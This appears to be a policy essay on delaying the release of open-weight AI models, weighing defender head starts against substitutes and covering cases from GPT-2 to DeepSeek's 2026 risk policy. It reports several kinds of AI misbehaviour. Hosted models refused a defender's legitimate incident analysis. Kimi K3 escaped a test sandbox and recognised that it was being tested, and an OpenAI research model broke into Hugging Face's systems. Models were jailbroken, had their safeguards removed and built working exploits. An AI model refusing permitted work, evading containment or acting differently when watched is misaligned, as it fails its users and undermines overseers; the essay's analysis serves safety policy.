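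Staging by size did not become general practice. OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, its next model, and sold hosted access instead. Leahy helped to found EleutherAI in 2020, a volunteer group that set out to make open equivalents of GPT-3, and in 2021 it published a model four times the size of GPT-2 without stages. Meta did use something close to OpenAI's method in 2022, when it published smaller versions of its OPT model and let researchers apply for the largest. By 2024 and 2025, however, the developers of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were publishing weights on the day they announced the models, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

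Some practices from OpenAI's staged release may have continued after it ended. OpenAI shared its experience with a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and non-profit groups. Giving outside testers access to models before release has since become common, though that may have happened anyway as models became more capable.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raised concerns about letting the developer pick those testers, as OpenAI had done with all four of GPT-2's partners. Testers may avoid publishing unflattering results for fear of losing access to the next model, and the developer may overlook people who would use the model in unexpected ways. The paper proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

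### Two leaks

In August 2022 the British company Stability AI gave researchers early access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and let other people try a hosted version. It planned to publish the weights soon afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Stability AI published them officially on 22 August.

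The company used the short interval to write a licence prohibiting certain harmful uses and to add a filter for sexual images. Anyone running the model on their own machine could turn the filter off with a small change to the code. There is little sign that the early stage prevented anything, and the short delay left little time to learn. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney already offered comparable pictures, but only on their companies' servers. Someone who wanted an illustration could use them instead, but they were much poorer substitutes for training a variant on photographs of a particular person.

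Meta tried to limit who could get LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models. On 24 February 2023, it announced four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and asked researchers to apply for the weights, partly to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the weights kept circulating.

Derivative work followed at once. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software that could run a quantized LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later a team at Stanford presented Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The team spent less than $600 on data and training. It soon took down its public demonstration because of the running costs and the model's false answers, but others had already used the team's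 data and method to make their own versions.

LLaMA is often cited as proof that open weights bring a burst of innovation. The timing suggests that many people had been waiting for a capable model they could run themselves, since the open models of the time were weaker for their size. Stanford's Alpaca did not need the leak, because Meta had invited university researchers to apply for access. The leak mattered more to hobbyists who wanted to repeat Stanford's work at home. Much of what they made, including llama.cpp, was software that later worked with many other models.

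We can't learn much from either leak about what a secure delay would have achieved, but both show that files shared with a large group can't be relied on to stay within it. GPT-2's partners received the full model without any known leak, but there were only four of them, and far fewer people wanted the model.

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 openly and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The leak may have encouraged this decision by making restrictions look futile, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers to build on its models.

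### The tests before gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, after postponing the release twice that summer. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time because its researchers had found something unexpected and impressive. On 11 July, a few days before the new date, he postponed it again for further safety tests and said that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The second postponement delayed the release by about three weeks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts gpt-oss as having no delay because OpenAI published the weights on the day it announced the finished model. This method leaves out any delay before the announcement.

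To assess the particular risk of open weights, OpenAI's researchers tried to do what a skilled and well-funded attacker would do after downloading gpt-oss (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to success on practice tasks, to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on hacking competitions.

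The strengthened model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the best of them. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish, and outside experts had reviewed the method.

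If the strengthened model had reached the "High" level, OpenAI would have had a strong reason not to release it. However, a test of biological knowledge does not establish what someone could make in a laboratory. OpenAI also set the threshold itself and had an interest in the outcome.

Other companies released substitutes even in these few weeks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 on the day Altman postponed gpt-oss for the second time, and Alibaba and Z.ai released strong open models later in July. These models lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss and gave developers alternatives to build on while OpenAI was testing.

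### Kimi K3 before and after its weights

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on a date it had announced in advance. Commercial pressures may explain the interval better than safety work. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies host the model.

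The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the time before the weights came out to examine the hosted model together. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests of hacking ability.

The first test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In the second test, each model attacked a simulated company network, a task that takes a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with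 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone gave it a way in. Real attacks would be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

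During the hosted stage, the testers could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on the browser test alone. They did not have the weights, so they could not fine-tune the model for attacks as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

UK AISI had just published a broader comparison in which GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute as saying it intended to test K3 on the same basis once the weights were public. UK AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but it still described only the selected tests of the hosted model.

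Moonshot kept to its release date. TechInformed reports that it released the weights and a technical report after the joint test, and there is no indication that the test's findings changed either one. The findings were not alarming enough to make a strong case for stopping, since closed models on the market were considerably better at the same tasks. But four days would have left little time to strengthen the safeguards even if Moonshot had wanted to. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* suggests that serious research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

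Other groups published their findings after the weights were out. In August the security firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had bypassed the restrictions of a test environment developed by UK AISI, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. In July the testing company Mindgard had found that it could get K3 and an older Kimi model to give answers their safeguards were meant to block on several dangerous subjects, including biological weapons, but it had not shown that the answers would work in practice. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekada 'güvenlik skandalı'* reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day of the weight release, and wrote again about a week later. Mindgard published a general account on 12 September and heard from Moonshot only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment.

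A longer hosted stage would have given Moonshot time to act on Mindgard's warning before it released the weights, though its slow reply suggests that it might not have acted. A period for outside testing is of little use if nobody at the developer is responsible for answering the testers.

Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited K3's behaviour after the release. It pointed out that the official assessment had covered the model's abilities but not whether it tended to deceive or manipulate people. Anzen's own measures of misbehaviour and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations of the model. K3 also nearly always recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour less reassuring. Some of the refusals Anzen recorded came from filters on the hosting company's servers rather than from K3 itself, so even after a release, testers need to run the weights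 on their own machines to be sure what they are measuring.

Few people could run K3 themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. In practice, a small hospital or an independent security researcher had to wait until another company offered K3 on acceptable terms or somebody made a smaller derivative.

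### Two promised releases in October 2026

The French company Mistral previewed its Large 4 model through its own servers on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, 23 days later, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral admitted that the model could make real cyberattacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly. In Mistral's own measurements, which apply only to the unaltered model, it refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks.

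Mistral gives a specialised variant to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, and says that the European Union's cybersecurity agency is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities. Neither arrangement explains why the general release took 23 days. As with K3, the company promised a release date before it could know what customers or testers would find. By Mistral's own account, Chinese open-weight models were already ahead on one widely used index of general ability, so people who needed a strong base model did not have to wait for Mistral's.

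Meta also kept its promise to open Muse Spark, about six months after launching it as a closed model. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* dates the release to 15 October. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) explains that the published version, Muse Spark Open, is based on Muse Spark 1.2, a later version than the one launched in the spring, and had further safety training for use outside Meta's own services. Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain on its servers.

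Meta thus used at least part of the time to change the model, which OpenAI did not report doing with GPT-2. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open passed release criteria derived from Meta's own safety framework. It is unclear how well the extra training withstands fine-tuning by outsiders.

The six-month wait also made the release less important. Kimi K3 was already available for download, and developers outside Meta had spent the summer building on other companies' models. In Meta's own comparison, Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, although Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

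### The cases compared

The table groups the releases by the reasons their developers gave. GPT-2 and gpt-oss are the cases where the developer used the delay to produce published evidence on misuse and considered that evidence before releasing the weights.

| Model | Withheld, and for how long | Use of the time | What the developer learned or changed | Substitutes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
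| **Stages or tests with a stated safety purpose** | | | | |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Three larger versions; 264 days for the largest | Partner studies, detection, monitoring of forums | Small gain in credibility from the last step; detectors too weak; release went ahead | Full-size copy from Brown after 189 days, then Salesforce's CTRL |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, except for approved researchers; leaked after about a week | Research by approved users | Control of the files failed; Meta published Llama 2 openly | Weaker open models |
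| gpt-oss, 2025 | Whole model; about three weeks for safety tests, after an earlier postponement for research | Fine-tuning to find the worst case | Model stayed below o3; release went ahead | Kimi K2 and other Chinese open models |
| **Mixed reasons** | | | | |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Weights, except for researchers; under two weeks between hosted access and the leak | Licence and removable image filter | Little time to learn | Hosted image generators |
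| Muse Spark, 2026 | Weights; about six months | Newer version with extra safety training, alongside closed commercial use | Met Meta's own release criteria | Kimi K3, stronger at coding |
| **Commercial or unstated reasons** | | | | |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Weights; 11 days | Hosted sales; outside cyber tests | Weak safeguards; no known change before release | GLM-5.2, a weaker open model; stronger closed ones |
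| Mistral Large 4, 2026 | Weights; 23 days | Hosted preview | Adjusted safeguards, with no stated link to the delay | Stronger Chinese open models |

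## When a delay gives defenders a head start

Developers can use a delay to study their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and gpt-oss. People outside the company can use it to protect themselves before the weights come out. A program's maintainers might fix flaws that the new model could find, and a hospital might install the fixes. Some developers arrange a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does. The window helps only if the defenders finish their work before attackers get the model or a comparable one.

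### How long to keep a software flaw secret

Security researchers have argued about a similar delay for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the company that makes the program, so that the company can fix it. Publishing the flaw immediately would tell attackers about it before a fix exists. But if nobody ever publishes it, the company has little reason to hurry, and attackers may find the flaw themselves.

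*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) works out how long a software vulnerability should be kept secret. In its model, a public body sets the period, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor money, while its customers bear much of the damage from attacks, so the vendor usually patches later than is best for society. The public body should therefore set a shorter period than the vendor would like. Allowing more time also does not always produce a better patch.

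Some evidence suggests that vendors respond to this pressure. In a 2010 study of real patches, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw became almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. But they measured the effect of publication, and a deadline announced in advance may work differently.

The usual deadline is now 90 days, which Google's Project Zero popularised. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, security expert Himanshu Anand thinks this practice is outdated. It assumes that whoever reports a flaw is probably the only person who has found it, which is less likely when many people can search the same code with language models.

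Even a finished patch protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it corrects. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits (attack programs) from 8 of them. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. The slowest of those took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Digital Today reports real attacks on two open-source programming tools, Langflow and Marimo, about 20 and 10 hours after the flaws they used were disclosed.

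A model's release date puts less pressure on defenders than a disclosure deadline does. A vendor given 90 days to fix a flaw knows what the flaw is and that it will be blamed for missing the deadline. A capable model can find flaws in thousands of programs, and most of their maintainers will not know which flaws it will find, or even that a release is coming. Defenders are therefore more likely to benefit from a delay if someone gives them the model, or its findings, and helps them act.

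### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for such preparation an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

Toner expects every such buffer to end, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The best model at any time may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a couple of years later a model of the same ability can often run on a high-end gaming chip. Someone who wants to attack a power grid only needs a model good enough for the task, even if better ones exist. Keeping that ability out of reach permanently would require more and more control over ordinary computers, which Toner considers unworkable and a threat to freedom.

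One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay open releases, which Toner supports for limited periods. Another is to recognise the danger earlier, which doesn't require withholding anything for longer. Suppose that in July a closed model becomes able to help a beginner make a known virus, and an equally capable open model appears the following January. Defenders have six months if they notice the ability when it arrives in July, and a year if tests had shown the previous January that it was coming.

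Much of the preparation does not require AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They argued that controlling the spread becomes harder as more developers build advanced AI, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

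Toner is not confident the buffers will be long enough. If AI advances very fast, several dangers could arrive together within a few years. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Toner limits the argument to people misusing AI and doubts that gradual adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

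A single developer only partly controls when a buffer ends. If a company holds back its weights for six months but a rival publishes an equally capable model after one month, the company has lengthened the buffer by only one month, while its own users still wait all six.

### A race between protection and substitutes

Daniel Commey puts this race into a formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Adversaries who lack the model may train a substitute, steal one, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for another developer's release. They find a substitute at a rate of λ a year, which takes 1/λ years on average. Selected defenders get the model immediately and finish deploying their protection at a rate of μ a year. Everyone else gets the weights after τ years. The window succeeds if the defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute and before everyone else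 gets the weights.

At time *t*, the defenders are still at work with probability *e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup> and the adversaries still have no substitute with probability *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Adding up the chances that the defenders finish first at each moment of the window gives

$$\int_0^{\tau}\mu e^{-\mu t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

The fraction on the right is the defenders' chance of winning if the weights never come out. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the release. Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so defenders need 4.8 months on average and adversaries need 12.6. The table applies these values to windows of 11 days (Kimi K3's delay) and 264 days (GPT-2's delay), then changes one value at a time.

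| Length of window | Commey's values | Adversaries need 4 months on average | Defenders need 1 month on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 months | 42% | 34% | 89% |
| 264 days | 66% | 45% | 93% |
| No public release | 72% | 45% | 93% |

In an 11-day window, the adversaries' speed makes almost no difference because they are unlikely to find a substitute that quickly. The defenders rarely finish in that time either. Helping the defenders work faster raises their chance of finishing in time from 7 to 30 per cent, whereas doubling the window to 22 days raises it only to 14 per cent. The adversaries' speed matters much more in long windows. If they need four months on average to find a substitute, the defenders' chance never exceeds 45 per cent, however long the developer waits.

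The figures for short windows are probably too high. The formula assumes that unfinished work is equally likely to be finished on any day, including the first, but a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and get people to install it. The formula also covers only one typical deployment and leaves out patches that don't work and leaks of the model by the selected defenders.

### Whom a restriction holds back

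Most defenders are not selected, so they too must look for a substitute while a developer withholds a model. A volunteer who maintains a small program is unlikely to steal weights or buy access through an intermediary. Commey therefore assumes that ordinary defenders are slower than sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and need about 17 months on average to find a substitute. On these assumptions, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Immediate release would have given the model to the remaining 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders.

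The conclusion depends on whether adversaries or defenders are faster at getting the restricted capability. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries take five years on average and defenders take eight months. A year of restriction keeps the capability from 82 per cent of the adversaries and only 22 per cent of the defenders. Restriction looks far better in that case, but nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

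Release can also do more harm than good even if it helps more defenders than sophisticated adversaries. Many people would misuse a model that is free and easy to run but would not bother to find a substitute if it were restricted. Restriction prevents almost all of this opportunistic misuse, while publication gives these people nearly the whole capability at once. Even removable safeguards may stop some of them. Commey also allows for permanent losses, in case the published weights turn out to help with something catastrophic.

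Commey compares four policies, including all of these effects: hosted or otherwise controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. With the illustrative values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey considered only windows of up to two years and warns against treating this length as a recommendation. The model also assumes steady yearly benefits, so it understates how much is lost by waiting that long if derivative work compounds.

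Commey then varied 13 of the assumptions and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations. Immediate release with safeguards won in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the window's wins were close to ties. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access won 32.3 per cent of the time with wider ranges, almost as often as release with safeguards (33.4 per cent), but only 7.7 per cent of the time with narrower ones.

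The amount of opportunistic misuse made a particularly large difference. Controlled access was the best option in 2.5 per cent of the combinations when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its assumed range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Commey assumed all of the input values instead of estimating them from data. It can therefore help identify which facts a release decision depends on, but it does not establish those facts.

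### How far open models trail closed ones

The closest available measurement is the open-closed lag, or how long after closed models the best open-weight models reach the same measured capability. Using an index that combines many tests of general capability, the research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its research summary, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for autumn 2025.

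UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to someone with a technical background to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from that February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched a closed model from November 2025. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

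Estimates of the lag also vary with the test. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. But on a test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost level with its Mythos Preview, which was only four months older. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed the attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

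The middle column of the table uses one of these lags as the adversaries' average time in Commey's formula. But a lag is the time between two models' release dates, and an adversary may get a capability much earlier or later than that. A spy agency that steals a closed model's weights does not have to wait for an open one. A small criminal group may need months after an open release to find suitable hardware and learn to use the model. Adversaries also need a substitute that can do their particular task, and a model with an equal average score may still fail at it.

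Attackers may get more out of an open model than testers do. UK AISI did not tune its methods to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. It also warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Defenders have the four-to-seven-month lag because other companies keep their best models closed, so the lag doesn't measure what defenders gain when the developer of an open model delays its release. When Z.ai holds back its weights for two weeks, defenders gain at most two more weeks, and less if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

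### What Mozilla fixed with early access

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was one of the defenders with access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

Restricted access explains only part of the improvement. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes it both to more capable models and to the developers' better methods for directing them and sorting useful reports from noise. The developers had also made progress with an earlier model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, more than all sources combined had reported in any single month of 2025. FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability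 Fix* attributes 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150 alone to an early version of Mythos Preview.

Mozilla would probably have fixed many of the same bugs if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on the day Mozilla got it. The early access was valuable because attackers could not use the model on Firefox before Mozilla fixed the bugs. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented. Many of the bugs might have been too hard to exploit, and attackers may already have known about others. Still, an attacker with Mythos Preview could have run the same search as Mozilla, so Mozilla's experience is better evidence of a useful head start than anything from the GPT-2 release.

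Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", but Mozilla is an unusually capable defender. Its security team could drop other work, it has one main product, and it can send updates to hundreds of millions of users. Commey's rate μ would be much lower for a hospital with old equipment that it can't switch off to install a patch.

Mozilla did not need the weights of Mythos Preview for this work. A developer that plans to publish its weights can therefore give selected defenders the same kind of early access by hosting the model for them first, but it has to decide when that period ends.

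### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own servers on 14 August 2026 but said it would delay publishing the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime it would test the model, strengthen its safeguards and give selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

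Z.ai and Chinese security teams had already used the company's systems to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that they found 2,436 in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. At launch, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects, some of which may already have had a fix.

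Two weeks is very little time to deal with so many flaws. A maintainer who learned of one on launch day and had the customary 90 days to fix it would still have had 76 days left when the weights were due for release. With Commey's illustrative rates, a two-week window gives defenders a 9 per cent chance of finishing first. A better plan would have tied the release to the share of serious flaws that maintainers had fixed and users had patched. Commey recommends conditions of this kind because reaching a set date doesn't show that anyone is protected.

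More help could also shorten the time maintainers need. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and passes them to the defenders who need to know. It has started to accept reports, but Commey notes that the announcement includes no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed.

The extra work on safeguards had little lasting effect. Kumari reports that once the weights were out, Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. It also altered the weights so that the model refused less but could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic sells competing closed models and benefits from doubts about open ones, but others can download the same weights and check this result.

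Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Mozilla's Firefox browser. Firefox is open source, so anyone can see a fix in its code before users receive it in an update. The researchers told the model which version to attack and let it read the code changes made since that version came out. According to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model picked out the security fixes, worked out which flaws they corrected and combined several flaws into one attack. A user only had to visit a web page, and the attacker could read any file on the computer.

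The attack worked against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and, according to Epoch AI, cost about $1,000. All six also relied on the same previously unpublished flaw to escape the protected part of the browser, so the successes were not independent. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed even though the researchers spent about $100,000.

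These attacks show a limit of any head start for defenders. Mozilla had removed hundreds of old flaws in the spring, but programmers keep adding new ones, and each published fix gives attackers a few days to exploit the flaw before users get the update. Delaying GLM-5.3 longer would have helped only if Mozilla had used the time to change how it ships updates. Epoch AI recommends shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. It also recommends against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

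### Hugging Face's incident analysis

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems behind Hugging Face's website, and the security team needed to find out what it had done. OpenAI later identified the main cause as one of its internal research models, which it had been running in hacking evaluations with reduced safeguards.

The security team used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models on their providers' servers, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Hugging Face blamed safeguards that treated the material as an attempt to attack someone. The team then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive details in the records away from outside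 companies.

Safeguards on hosted models, not a delay in publishing weights, held back a defender here at a critical time. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before. If it had waited another three months, Hugging Face could have tried DeepSeek V4-Pro, an already available open model that UK AISI placed only slightly behind GLM-5.2 on short tasks. Sorting through records may not need the best open model. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused, and nobody has compared how long the analysis would have taken with other models or by hand.

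People disagree about how far the case generalises. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face also had staff who could set up a large model during an emergency, which few hospitals have.

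Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards on hosted models and that organisations have a tested model ready on their own machines for work that the hosted ones refuse. Commey adds that an organisation could hold such a model privately, without the developer publishing it. Providers could also offer an emergency mode for incident responders they have already identified, with a separate workspace and a record of everything the model does. Attackers would try to steal the credentials for that mode, so providers would need to test it against theft before anyone relied on it.

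## Rules for releasing weights in stages

Z.ai set its own delay for GLM-5.3 without needing anyone else's approval. A general rule would specify in advance what must happen before a developer widens access to a model. The condition could be a date, a comparison with existing models, a safety test or a defensive milestone, such as most users having installed fixes for the flaws the model can find.

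| What opens the next stage | Evidence needed | Who judges it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | None | Anyone | The date arrives before defenders are ready, or long after the delay has stopped helping them |
| A comparison with existing models | Scores for the new model and the best existing ones in each area of risk | Usually the developer | Each release raises the limit for the next |
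| A safety test | Results from people who have removed the safeguards and tried to strengthen the model | The developer, testers it hires or a public institute | The test misses an ability, or somebody later finds a better way to bring it out |
| A defensive milestone | Counts of fixed flaws, updated systems or similar protections | Software maintainers or security agencies | Defenders never reach the target, or reach it only for the dangers they know about |

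Most real proposals combine several of these conditions.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a summary of its new risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It assigns each model a level, from L1 to L3, by comparing the model with existing ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns these levels separately for each area, so a model with average overall scores can still face strict conditions if it is good at hacking.

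An L1 model is less capable in the area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish an L1 model's weights once the model passes the applicable safety evaluations.

An L2 model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier. Before publishing its weights, DeepSeek must compare the model's risks with the company's red lines, the limits beyond which it considers a risk unacceptable. It must also apply strict safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* adds that the company must consider releasing L2 weights in stages, which leaves it free to decide against it.

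An L3 model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish its weights unless the analysis finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally. The committee must approve these releases too. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), if the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities. At all three levels, when DeepSeek tests a model it may release for download, it does so without the safeguards of its hosted service.

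*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it invites outside experts when necessary. Some members will therefore decide on products that their own teams built or plan to sell. Outsiders cannot check the safety margin if DeepSeek only records it internally. The red lines also leave room for judgement. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (Actualno, 2026), a Bulgarian news report, quotes DeepSeek as saying that they rest mainly on expert opinion and an emerging international discussion.

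Measuring the frontier will also be difficult. DeepSeek can download a rival's open model and fine-tune it to measure its capabilities, but it can usually reach a closed model only through the owner's servers, which may block requests that resemble an attack. DeepSeek could therefore underestimate the closed model and treat its own as L3 too early, which would err on the side of caution. It would be more dangerous for DeepSeek to underestimate its own model by putting too little effort into testing it.

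### Three small steps

A comparison rule can allow a series of releases that it would have blocked as a single release. In the earlier example of marginal risk, 50 of 1,000 people who attempt a harmful task succeed with what is already available. Suppose the rule lets a developer publish any model that adds no more than 10 successes to the current number. Company A publishes a model that raises the number to 59. Company B's model then raises it to 68, and company C's to 77. Each adds 9 successes, so all three pass, but together they add 27, nearly three times the limit. If company C had published first, the rule would have blocked its model.

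Comparing every model with the original baseline of 50 would prevent this. Company A's model would still pass, but company B's, at 18 above the baseline, would fail. But once company A's model is public, blocking company B's would prevent only 9 successes, and everyone would lose the benefits of a better model. Someone would also have to decide when defences have improved enough to justify a new baseline.

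Both of DeepSeek's reference points move over time. A model as good at hacking as today's best closed model would be at L3 now. If open models catch up in four to seven months, as UK AISI's estimate of the lag suggests, the same model would drop to L2 and soon afterwards to L1, even if nobody's defences had improved. The red lines limit this drift because they do not depend on what other companies publish, but the policy requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If a rival published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker one as L1 and release it after only the ordinary safety evaluations.

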